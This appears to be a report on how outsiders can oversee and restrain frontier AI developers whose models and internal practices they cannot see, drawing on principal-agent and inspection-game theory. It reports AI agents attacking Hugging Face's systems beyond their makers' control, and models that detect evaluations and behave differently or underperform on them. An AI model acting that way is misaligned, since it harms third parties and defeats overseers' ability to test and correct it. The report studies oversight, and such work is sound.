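# Restraining AI developers whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect

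## What outsiders cannot see, and what a restraint protocol is

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains and runs the most capable AI models of its time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such a model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. In a training run, large banks of specialised chips adjust the weights step by step using enormous data sets, so no engineer writes them by hand. The developer tests the trained model and often uses it inside the company (internal deployment) before selling access.

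Governments, courts, independent evaluators, rival firms and parts of the public all want some say over this process because they fear that the models will help people build weapons or will act against their makers' instructions. This report uses "overseer" to mean anyone outside a developer's management who tries to check or limit the developer. Overseers work under opacity, meaning that they cannot see, or cannot interpret, what they need to judge the developer.

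Outsiders may be unable to see what happens inside a developer's models, what happens inside the company, or why its managers decide as they do. A case from 2026 raises questions about all three. That summer it emerged that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the cause was an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

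### Computation, conduct and reasons

Nobody, including the developer, can fully explain how a model produces its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, lists this among the gaps in scientific understanding. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and the techniques for explaining a model's inner workings rest on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead. A regulator that obtained the model's weights would face the same problem.

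People inside the company, by contrast, know how it conducts itself or can look it up, including which training runs are under way, what staff use the newest model for, how it scored in internal tests, and what went wrong. The review classes these matters as information asymmetries, in which one party to a relationship knows relevant things that the other does not, and notes that they would remain even if the scientific gaps closed. Developers have some legitimate reasons to stay silent, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but silence can also hide bad practice.

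Disclosure can reveal a developer's conduct if an overseer knows what to ask for, which is difficult with internal deployment. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The paper describes a circular problem in which the regulator needs facts about computing power, capabilities and use to establish that a law applies, but has no authority to compel those facts until it has done so. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities of their internal models, how the models are used, the safety measures around them and how they are governed. Usage matters because a developer may have its models write training data or evaluate other models, and so shape the next generation before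 any outsider has seen the current one.

It would be a mistake to treat conduct as a poor substitute for what one would really like to inspect, the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a statement by a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, holds that, for many risks, a company's working rules, checks and habits count for as much as the properties of its model. One of its examples is whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), likewise asks for independent assessment of companies' training, deployment and oversight practices alongside the systems. (Apollo sells evaluation and has an interest in wider access, though the point about monitoring holds regardless.)

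Reasons are the hardest of the three to classify. A developer can publish its reasons for releasing a model or relaxing a rule, and they may be true, but an outsider who wants to check them needs records from when the decision was made, such as drafts, messages and objections from colleagues. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff of four outside organisations work as "embedded assessors" with access to internal systems. Yet none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). When a developer discloses its reasons, outsiders therefore tend to get the official version, plus whatever documents an overseer has the power to obtain.

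### Kinds of opacity, and which of them disclosure can cure

Scholars were classifying kinds of opacity well before frontier AI. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguished three in algorithms that classify and rank people: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, most people's inability to read code (technical illiteracy), and the difficulty even experts have in understanding machine learning at scale. She separated them because each calls for a different remedy. For example, publishing code helps against secrecy but does little for people who cannot read it.

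In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Tony Rost applies that move to whole governance arrangements instead of single algorithms, and proposes six forms. Rost directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, a small research organisation in Portland, Oregon.

Proprietary opacity, which Burrell calls secrecy, occurs when an owner withholds information that outsiders could understand. One example is COMPAS, a statistical program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and that trade-secret law shields from inspection. Complexity opacity comes from volume. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review any one of the more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, but keeping up with all of them strains its staff. Regulatory opacity arises when a law is translated into practice. For example, European standards bodies turn "fairness"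 in the EU AI Act into technical specifications, but they lack the democratic mandate of the parliament that chose the word.

Epistemic opacity means that the AI field has no equivalent of the verification method an overseer wants to borrow. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors can count centrifuges, but nobody can count a model's capabilities in the same way. A test can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Adversarial opacity occurs when the system being tested detects the test and behaves differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Self-referential opacity occurs when the company under oversight also writes the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results, as with developers' voluntary commitments.

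Rost separates the first four forms of opacity from the other two. He argues that proprietary, complexity, regulatory and epistemic opacity come from a system's surroundings, so changing the surroundings changes what an overseer can see. With adversarial and self-referential opacity, the overseen party either adapts to disclosure or controls both the disclosure and its interpretation, so more transparency does not reduce the problem. He draws from this the testable prediction that a very capable but passive system, such as a climate model, should stay governable through disclosure, while a less capable system that responds strategically should not.

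The boundary between curable and incurable opacity is not clear-cut. Rost's text treats epistemic opacity as curable, but his summary table lists disclosure as insufficient for it, on the ground that no institutional reform makes capabilities countable. In the same table, disclosure is only partially sufficient for complexity and regulatory opacity. Of the six forms, only plain secrecy has an unqualified "yes". Perhaps the boundary marks where the overseen party starts to adapt rather than where disclosure stops being enough.

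The scheme also understates how much the two forms beyond the line differ. No statute can remove adversarial opacity, because it is in the model's computation, but self-referential opacity is the absence of an outside body, and people can create one. Rost wrote in April 2026 that voluntary commitments leave no external standpoint. By November OpenAI had admitted its four assessors, though it still had a say in the terms. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. The assessors have a partial external standpoint, and whether it grows depends on bargaining and law.

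### Six arrangements compared

Rost's second contribution is a comparison of six arrangements that already exist. The yardstick comes from a companion paper, Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, which argues that theories of government quietly assume rulers and ruled to be of roughly comparable intelligence. It derives six dimensions from political theory:

- legitimacy: can those whom a decision binds accept the reasons for it?
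- accountability: must the overseen party explain itself to someone with power to act?
- corrigibility: can an outside body correct or halt the system?
- non-domination: can the people affected contest decisions?
- subsidiarity: does authority sit at the lowest level that can use it effectively?
- institutional resilience: does the arrangement survive the failure of a part?

He asked the same six questions about every case and answered each on a four-point scale from strong to failing. The table lists the cases in order from the least to the most capable AI systems, except for the IAEA, which he includes only as an analogy.

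| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Accountability | Subsidiarity | Corrigibility | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US courts | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strong | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
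| IAEA safeguards (analogy) | Adequate | Strained | Strong | Strong | Strained | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained | Strained | Failing |

Leaving the IAEA aside, the number of strained or failing marks per row is 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6. Rost infers that strain broadly grows with the capability of the systems, and that legitimacy and non-domination suffer more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. He argues that this second pattern arises because people must be able to follow what a system does before they can accept or contest it, whereas a recall power or a backup institution works without such understanding.

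One author made all 36 ratings in the table using his own framework, and no second rater has checked them. He flags three as borderline in an appendix, and a fourth looks even less secure. By his criteria, corrigibility fails where no external mechanism can correct or halt the system, and he reports that no institution can compel a frontier developer to withdraw a model. Yet he rates voluntary commitments "strained" because companies can correct themselves. He concedes that a reviewer could object. The totals are also close. Across the five AI cases, legitimacy and non-domination are each strained or failing four times, resilience three times and corrigibility twice, so changing one rating would be enough to put resilience level with legitimacy.

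The larger problem is a confound that Rost calls the most important limitation. The most capable systems in his sample are also overseen by the weakest institutions, and six cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Without the voluntary commitments, the series is 3, 1, 3, 4, which Rost says would not support even a hypothesis. Ordering the cases by the age of their institutions would fit about as well. The FDA, which has statutory powers and long experience, oversees more complex technology than the sentencing courts do and shows less strain. The table is therefore more useful as an inventory of who holds which powers than as evidence that capable AI defeats oversight.

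### Accountability, and halting what one does not understand

The accountability column is based on a definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. His 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which is about the European Union rather than AI, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The relationship has three stages. First, the actor must inform the forum about its conduct and explain it. Second, the forum can question the actor about whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Third, the forum can pass judgment, after which the actor may face consequences. Rost calls these information, debate and judgment.

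For Bovens, transparency alone does not count as accountability, because publishing a document obliges nobody in particular to examine it and gives nobody an answer. The forum also need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman or audit office usually cannot enforce anything; it exposes the failing, and parliament applies the pressure. An evaluator without legal powers can therefore help hold an AI developer accountable, as long as somebody else is ready to act on the findings.

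Rost adds that the conditions make different demands on an overseer. Information is useful only to a forum that can understand it, while passing judgment requires power. He concludes that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its internal architecture. The FDA's recall authority works this way.

An overseer can order a halt without understanding a model's computation, but it has to see enough of the developer's conduct to know that a training run exists and to have some ground for stopping it. An overseer that understands little will also find it hard to tell a false alarm from a real one, and stopping a run costs the developer money and delays its work. One answer is to settle the grounds for a halt in advance. The FDA does something similar for medical devices that keep changing after approval, agreeing with the manufacturer beforehand which changes are acceptable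 and which conditions reopen the review. Rost suggests that frontier developers could fix capability thresholds and test methods in the same way, with an outside body brought in whenever a company goes beyond them.

### The five parts of a restraint protocol

Here, a "restraint protocol" means a procedure that limits a developer, though the field has no settled name or definition for one. It has five parts: a trigger (the event that sets it off), a duty (what the developer must then do), evidence (what shows whether the trigger occurred and the duty was met), a verifier (who examines that evidence) and a consequence (what follows a breach).

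The closest established form of a restraint protocol is the if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, describes a commitment that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary until they are. In this report's running example, the sample promise, a developer promises to halt a training run if tests show a named dangerous capability, and to keep it halted until stated safeguards are in place.

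The trigger is a test result. Suppose the named capability is the Carnegie Endowment's example, that the model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. The promise must still specify which tests count, what score counts as having the capability, and how often the model must be tested during the training run. If it doesn't specify how often, a developer could keep the promise by not testing.

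The duty is to halt, but this leaves unclear whether staff may keep using the half-trained model internally or start a second run from a saved copy of its weights. The duty also needs an end, and "until stated safeguards are in place" doesn't specify who decides that they are.

An overseer would want evidence such as the test results, logs or records of chip use showing that the run stopped, and some demonstration that the safeguards work. At first, only the developer has this evidence. The sample promise specifies no verifier, so by default the developer verifies itself, which is a small example of Rost's self-referential opacity. The promise also specifies no consequence for breaking it, so the only penalty is damage to the company's reputation if someone outside finds out.

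As companies would most naturally word it, such a promise supplies two of the five parts. The missing parts are evidence, a verifier and a consequence, which correspond closely to Bovens's conditions of information, a forum that can ask questions, and judgment, respectively. They matter because the promise can fail in several ways that outsiders would not see. The model might score low on a test because it recognised that it was being tested. The company might halt the run it had reported and continue one it had not. Or its managers might declare the safeguards sufficient because a rival has just announced a release, but give a technical reason.

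## How developers come to know and decide more than their overseers

If a developer had made the sample promise, its managers could quickly find out whether the company was keeping it, while an overseer would need the company's help. Part of this advantage is unavoidable because the work happens on the developer's own computers. The rest comes from contracts, laws and habits that people could change.

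### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is probably the largest source of the imbalance. Pieced together from *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Staff begin to work with a new model once it is useful. They often get a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests, because employees are not anonymous customers.
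2. Engineers connect the model to the company's systems. Depending on its permissions, it can then read private code, run programs, start training runs and call on other models.
3. Staff give it real work, which may include designing experiments and writing code for its successor.
4. Engineers keep changing it. They may train it further on the company's own code or split off variants for different jobs, and they have no customers who need a stable version.
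5. The company adds safeguards and releases a version to the public, or keeps the model to itself.

A public release produces evidence that the developer does not control, because users complain, researchers probe the model and journalists write about it. Before release, outsiders learn what the company chooses to tell them. The company may also move from experimenting with a model to relying on it without any clear starting date, which makes it harder to apply a law that requires an assessment before deployment.

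In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues predicted that companies would keep more of their best models for internal use. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest workers, so a model that can do part of their job helps its owner build the next one sooner, and a leading company might gain more from that than from selling access. They acknowledged that outsiders knew little about internal deployment at the time. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since brought one such model to light. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI attributed the attack in its report mainly to a research model comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small number of staff used the model, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

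### Why a regulator may not be able to ask

A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then demands information, judges whether the company has complied, and enforces the law. With an internal model, it can get stuck at the first step, as already described, because it needs facts to establish its authority but can't demand them until that authority is established.

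*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examines the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would make developers hand over code, training data and weights to the Department of Energy on request, but officials can only send a request to a company they know about. The bill also forbids deployment by companies that do not comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban does not cover internal use. A company could run a very capable internal system for years in breach of the bill, and officials could not detect it unless an employee told them or the company eventually released the model.

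Regulators don't need secret information to know that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train frontier models, so they at least know which of the best-known developers to question. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large frontier developers to register with the state. Knowing what to ask for is harder. Officials learn from registration that a company exists, but not which models it runs internally or how capable they are, and a power to demand documents is of little use to officials who don't know that the documents exist. A standing duty to list internal systems above some level of capability would solve this problem, provided that someone could check the list.

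### Who sets the terms of an outside review

An outside evaluator needs access to the model, computing power to run it, skilled staff and time. The developer controls the access and computing power, and usually the time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to provide adequate amounts of each, but what counts as adequate is debatable.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the terms that developers gave outside testers of their 2025 models. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave no tester more than three weeks of continuous access. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind allowed up to five weeks but limited how many queries a tester could send. Google DeepMind did not name the testers, and its own staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. OpenAI's testers worked under confidentiality agreements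 and needed approval to publish anything from the period before release. OpenAI also had the final say on which of their findings went into the system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

Despite these terms, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its full report on GPT-5, and OpenAI let evaluators publish freely about tests they ran on the released model. The timing of outside tests seems a more serious restriction. OpenAI's finished after the company had deployed GPT-5 broadly among its own staff, so they could inform the decision to sell the model but not the decision to use it internally. xAI reported that outside tests of Grok 4 finished before broad internal deployment. Both companies' accounts are hard to check because much of the comparison rests on answers to the institute's survey.

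A regulator that obtained better terms would still need people who can interpret the results, and it has to compete with developers to hire them.

Developers can also change their plans before outsiders hear of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a hypothetical company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be a substantially different system, but the company has reported nothing because each change was too small to count under criteria it wrote itself. Published policies can change in the same way. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered an outside review which found that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols".

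Outsiders sometimes have no part in a developer's decision even when it is public. In 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have required this choice and no government could have blocked a wide release.

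### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 the model and its release; and 36 its use. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond with corrections or new disclosures, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

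The companies' final average on the index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about what goes into their models, averaging 9.2 points out of 34, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three points there. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell how much of a good test score comes from questions that were in the training data.

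The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, but it is hard to say how much of the fall is real. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, 55 were new, and the team deliberately made several others stricter. It also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which were at the bottom of the table. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also urges caution about the comparison.

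Two other changes are better evidence because they don't depend on the scoring. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted prepared transparency reports, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025. Companies probably did become less willing to disclose information, but the 17-point drop is not a good measure of how much less.

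In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting weights from theft. A second study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

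The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with its report that none of the other companies satisfied more than two of the three indicators. Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34.4%), and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average was 92.2%, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that don't make models that generate these got the points automatically.

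Despite its title, the study cannot show whether companies kept their word. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Some of those 11 companies may guard their weights well without saying so, while others may do very little, and several hardly develop models at all. Outsiders cannot tell which companies are protecting their weights, and two years after the promises the White House had created no mechanism for checking.

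The ranking also depends heavily on the questions. OpenAI led on the White House commitments, many of which concern safety testing and public reporting, but was in the middle group of the transparency index, which has many more questions about data and computing power.

### Who knew what during two incidents

Scores like these measure what developers publish in ordinary times, while the attack on Hugging Face tested what they know and disclose when something goes wrong. The table combines dates from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

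| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Agents enter its production systems on the 11th; it cuts off their access on the 13th | Has not connected its own tests with the attack |
| 16 | Discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | Asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI is affected |
| 19 | Still does not know | Discovers that its agents attacked software in its own network, and begins to revoke credentials |
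| 20 | Tells OpenAI that it has already revoked the stolen credentials | Realises that the two incidents are the same |
| 21 | Says it believes OpenAI had no malicious intent | Announces that its models were responsible |

For most of this period, then, OpenAI held the evidence but had not put it together, so it was apparently not hiding what it knew. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, counts about ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation, but by Willison's timeline, slow detection accounts for almost all of that delay. The developer's advantage in such a case is having the logs, which are useful only once someone reads them.

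Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did but could not identify them. In its disclosure, quoted in Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, it considered whether someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or was using a freely downloadable model without restrictions. The main model responsible in fact existed only inside OpenAI, and outsiders had no reason to suspect it.

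After 20 July, OpenAI knew the cause and decided when to explain it, which is a more familiar kind of asymmetry. Fortune (2026) reports that by 24 July neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face published a detailed account five days later, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts it with OpenAI's much shorter update. OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August, more than five weeks after it recognised the agents as its own. It had said early on that it would publish once its review was complete, and a hasty account might well have contained errors. But OpenAI asked its outside reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), which left out the days when the company was working out what had happened and whom to tell.

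In the other incident, a government waited longer to find out. A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. The dates alone don't show whether the access was noticed late or reported late. A reporting deadline can shorten a delay in reporting, but it does little about slow detection, so the remedy depends on the cause.

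### The case for secrecy

Developers have reasons for withholding information, and outside experts accept many of them. The clearest reason is the risk that someone will steal a model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's restrictions, and a detailed public account of how a company guards them would help a thief. Wang and colleagues concede this, even though they marked companies down for saying too little about their security. They add that each of their security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

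Developers also argue that secrecy helps prevent misuse. Publishing exactly how Mythos broke into software would have given criminals the method before anyone had repaired the flaws. Just Security considers Anthropic's handling of the model reasonable, and objects only that the public had to rely on the company's goodwill. It also notes reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos within weeks. Developers can cite those reports as proof that they need to be careful, but they are also a good reason for somebody else to check the developers' security.

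Customers' privacy is a good reason to keep individual conversations confidential, but not to withhold aggregate figures. The transparency index's criteria include disclosing anonymised data on what people use a model for, and some developers have already published such figures.

The disagreement is over whether competition justifies secrecy. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* accepts that developers have legitimate trade secrets in their models, training methods and tests, and that information given to a regulator might leak or come out under transparency laws. But bank, nuclear and drug regulators face the same difficulty and inspect confidential material without publishing it. These risks are therefore a much better reason to limit who sees the information and how they store it than to show it to nobody. Building the secure facilities and hiring the staff would take considerable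 effort.

Evaluators need secrecy too. The EU code bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's permission. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model to answer them.

### What developers need from others

Overseers who know less than developers still have some power over them, because developers depend on things that others control. The EU can set conditions for selling in its market. A government that buys AI services can write disclosure into the contract, and courts can order a company to produce documents, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show. Advanced chips come from a small group of suppliers, which Just Security calls a chokepoint that governments can "actually grip". Stix and colleagues suggest that developers reveal more about their internal systems in return for access to energy and government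 help with security.

These powers don't all apply to the same conduct. Refusing market access doesn't restrain a company that never intends to sell its model. But every large model needs chips and electricity, even if only employees use it, so controlling those supplies is a more promising way to restrain internal deployment than controlling sales. An electricity supplier, however, learns nothing about what a model can do.

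Overseers tend to be strongest when a developer needs their consent. In 2025 OpenAI had to reach a deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure itself so that it could eventually sell shares to the public. The agreement with California left OpenAI's original non-profit in control and gave the non-profit a year to appoint another director with no seat on the company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, complains that this was the bare minimum and that nine of the non-profit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

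## Deterring breaches that may go unseen

A regulator trying to restrain a developer faces a problem that economists have long studied in insurance and employment. One party, the principal, wants another, the agent, to behave in a certain way but cannot watch everything the agent does. The agent may do something the principal cannot observe, which economists call hidden action, or know something the principal does not, which they call hidden information. The sample promise involves hidden action because the regulator cannot observe whether the developer really stopped its training run. It also involves hidden information once the developer has tested the half-trained model for the dangerous capability, because the developer then knows whether the model has it and the regulator does not.

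Most of the theory assumes that agents do whatever benefits them most. A developer's managers may be more scrupulous, but an overseer who cannot check their motives has to plan for the possibility that they are not.

### Which evidence is worth using

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) studies contracts between a principal and an agent whose actions are hidden. The agent chooses how much effort to make, and the principal sees only the result, which depends partly on that effort and partly on chance. A flat wage gives the agent no reason to try, while pay that depends on the result exposes the agent to bad luck, which a cautious person will accept only for extra money. The best available contract is a compromise, and it is worse than what the two could agree on if the principal could observe effort. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely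 to run before it breaks. With the numbers Holmstrom chose, the repairman makes half the effort he would if the owner could watch him.

More evidence can improve the contract, and Holmstrom's main result identifies which evidence does so. An extra signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the result already reveals. Let a be the action, x the result, y the extra signal, and f(x, y; a) the probability of seeing x and y together when the agent chooses a. The signal is worthless exactly when this probability splits into two factors:

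f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

The action a then appears only alongside x, so someone who already knows x learns nothing more about a from y. If the machine's owner can find out that the repairman had no control over the part that broke, that finding passes the test, and the owner should pay the repairman more when the machine breaks for that reason.

For an AI regulator, x might be whether a developer had a serious incident this year. Careful developers sometimes have incidents and careless ones often don't, so a penalty that depends on incidents alone punishes bad luck. Monitoring logs would help because they reflect how careful the company was. A press release about its commitment to safety adds no information if the company would have issued it regardless of how careful it was. Electricity use during a promised halt is a noisy signal, since the data centre is also used for other work,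 but Holmstrom's result implies that even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use.

That condition about cost matters a great deal, because the result doesn't indicate how valuable a signal is. Holmstrom suggests saving money by investigating only after a bad outcome, or at random. Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, study an agent who must both do the work and honestly announce when it is finished, much as a developer must both run its tests and report them. In that setting, whether a signal belongs in the contract also depends on how severe the conflict of interest is.

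### When a breach pays

Evidence restrains a developer only if something follows from it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats offenders as ordinary decision-makers who break a law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time in other ways. Suppose that a breach brings a developer a gain G, that the overseer detects it with probability π, and that the developer then pays a penalty F. In Becker's formula the offender keeps the gain even after conviction. For a company that cares only about its average return, the breach is worth G − πF, so deterrence requires:

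πF ≥ G

An overseer may be able to take the gain away as well, for instance by making the developer delete a model that it trained in breach of a promise. The developer then receives G with probability 1 − π and loses F with probability π. Deterrence requires πF ≥ (1 − π)G, which rearranges to:

π ≥ G / (G + F)

Suppose, for illustration, that secretly continuing a halted run is worth 10% of the developer's annual turnover, and that the fine is 3% of turnover, the EU AI Act's usual ceiling for developers of general-purpose models. If detection removes the gain, the overseer must catch at least 10/13 of breaches, or about 77%, to deter the developer. If the developer keeps the gain, no detection rate is high enough, because even a developer certain to be caught could pay the fine and still be better off by 7% of turnover.

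The table instead shows the fine, as a share of turnover, that would deter the same breach at different detection rates.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if detection removes the gain | Fine needed if the developer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| 77% | 3% | 13% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 30% | 40% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% |

Most real breaches would probably fall between the two columns. A court can order a company to delete a model's weights, but its engineers will remember what they learned from the training run, and a model that has already generated training data for its successor has passed on some of its value. If detection removes a share r of the gain, the condition becomes π(F + rG) ≥ G. With the figures above, r must be at least 70% even when detection is certain. An overseer that can impose only small fines must therefore rely mostly on undoing the breach.

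*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) builds this power into a game about machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. An operator that fails an audit pays a fine and must carry out the unlearning it skipped, which makes its model less useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the reputational damage to the company, L, to the fine, F, so a firm complies when the cost of compliance is below π(F + L). In the example, if detection were certain, a loss of business worth 7% of turnover would be just enough to deter a developer that kept its gain.

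A cap on fines prevents an overseer of AI developers from making up for rare detection with severe punishment, so it has to find more breaches. Without a cap, if only the product πF matters (the chance of being caught times the fine), a government can save on police and courts by catching few offenders and punishing them severely. Becker suggests that this helps to explain the harsh sentences of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and America. He also reports a common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States mostly supported this view, though burglars and car thieves may be a poor guide to how a company's managers respond.

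### The inspection game

So far π has been a fixed number. In practice inspectors decide how often to look, and they look less if they expect to find nothing. Arms-control researchers were among the first to analyse this choice. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a limited number of items or events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses of such models in auditing, environmental surveillance and other fields.

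In a simple version for AI, the developer chooses whether to comply or breach, and the overseer chooses whether to inspect. Neither sees the other's choice. An inspection costs the overseer c and finds a breach with probability d, the detection power. If the overseer inspects with probability p, a breach is detected with probability π = pd. If a breach is detected, the developer loses the gain and pays the fine, and the harm is prevented. An undetected breach does the overseer harm H. Each cell gives the developer's payoff and then the overseer's.

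| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 0; −c | 0; 0 |
| **Developer breaches** | (1 − d)G − dF; −c − (1 − d)H | G; −H |

If inspection is worth its cost when there is a breach (dH > c) and powerful enough to deter one (d > G/(G + F)), no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the overseer always inspects, the developer complies, so the overseer has no reason to keep paying for inspections. Once it stops, the developer breaches. The only equilibrium is mixed: each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

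For the developer, complying brings 0 and a breach brings G − pd(G + F) on average. These are equal when the inspection rate is:

p* = G / (d(G + F))

For the overseer, inspecting costs c and prevents harm of dH if there is a breach. If q is the probability of a breach, inspecting is just worth its cost when:

q* = c / (dH)

If a breach gains the developer 10 (G), the fine is 3 (F) and an inspection detects a breach 90% of the time (d), the overseer inspects about 85% of the time. If an inspection costs 1 and an undetected breach costs 20, the developer breaches 5.6% of the time. Doubling the fine to 6 lowers the inspection rate to 69% but leaves the breach rate at 5.6%, because the formula for the breach rate, q*, does not include F.

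*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) made this result well known with the example of speeding drivers and the police. When the penalty rises, drivers at first speed less. The police then catch few people and cut their patrols, so speeding becomes worthwhile again. Tsebelis argues that people miss this because they treat the police like the weather, which doesn't respond to what drivers do. He extends the argument to regulated industries and concludes that anyone who wants fewer breaches should change the inspector's payoffs. In the formula, this means making inspections cheaper or more powerful, or making a missed breach worse for the overseer.

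Funding is one way to change those payoffs. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses language models as players in a game among users, developers and regulators, in which regulators choose between enforcement and leniency. It mentions funding regulators through taxes on sales of AI products. Such a tax would provide more money for inspections as the industry grew, but it might also make a regulator reluctant to stop a developer whose sales help fund it.

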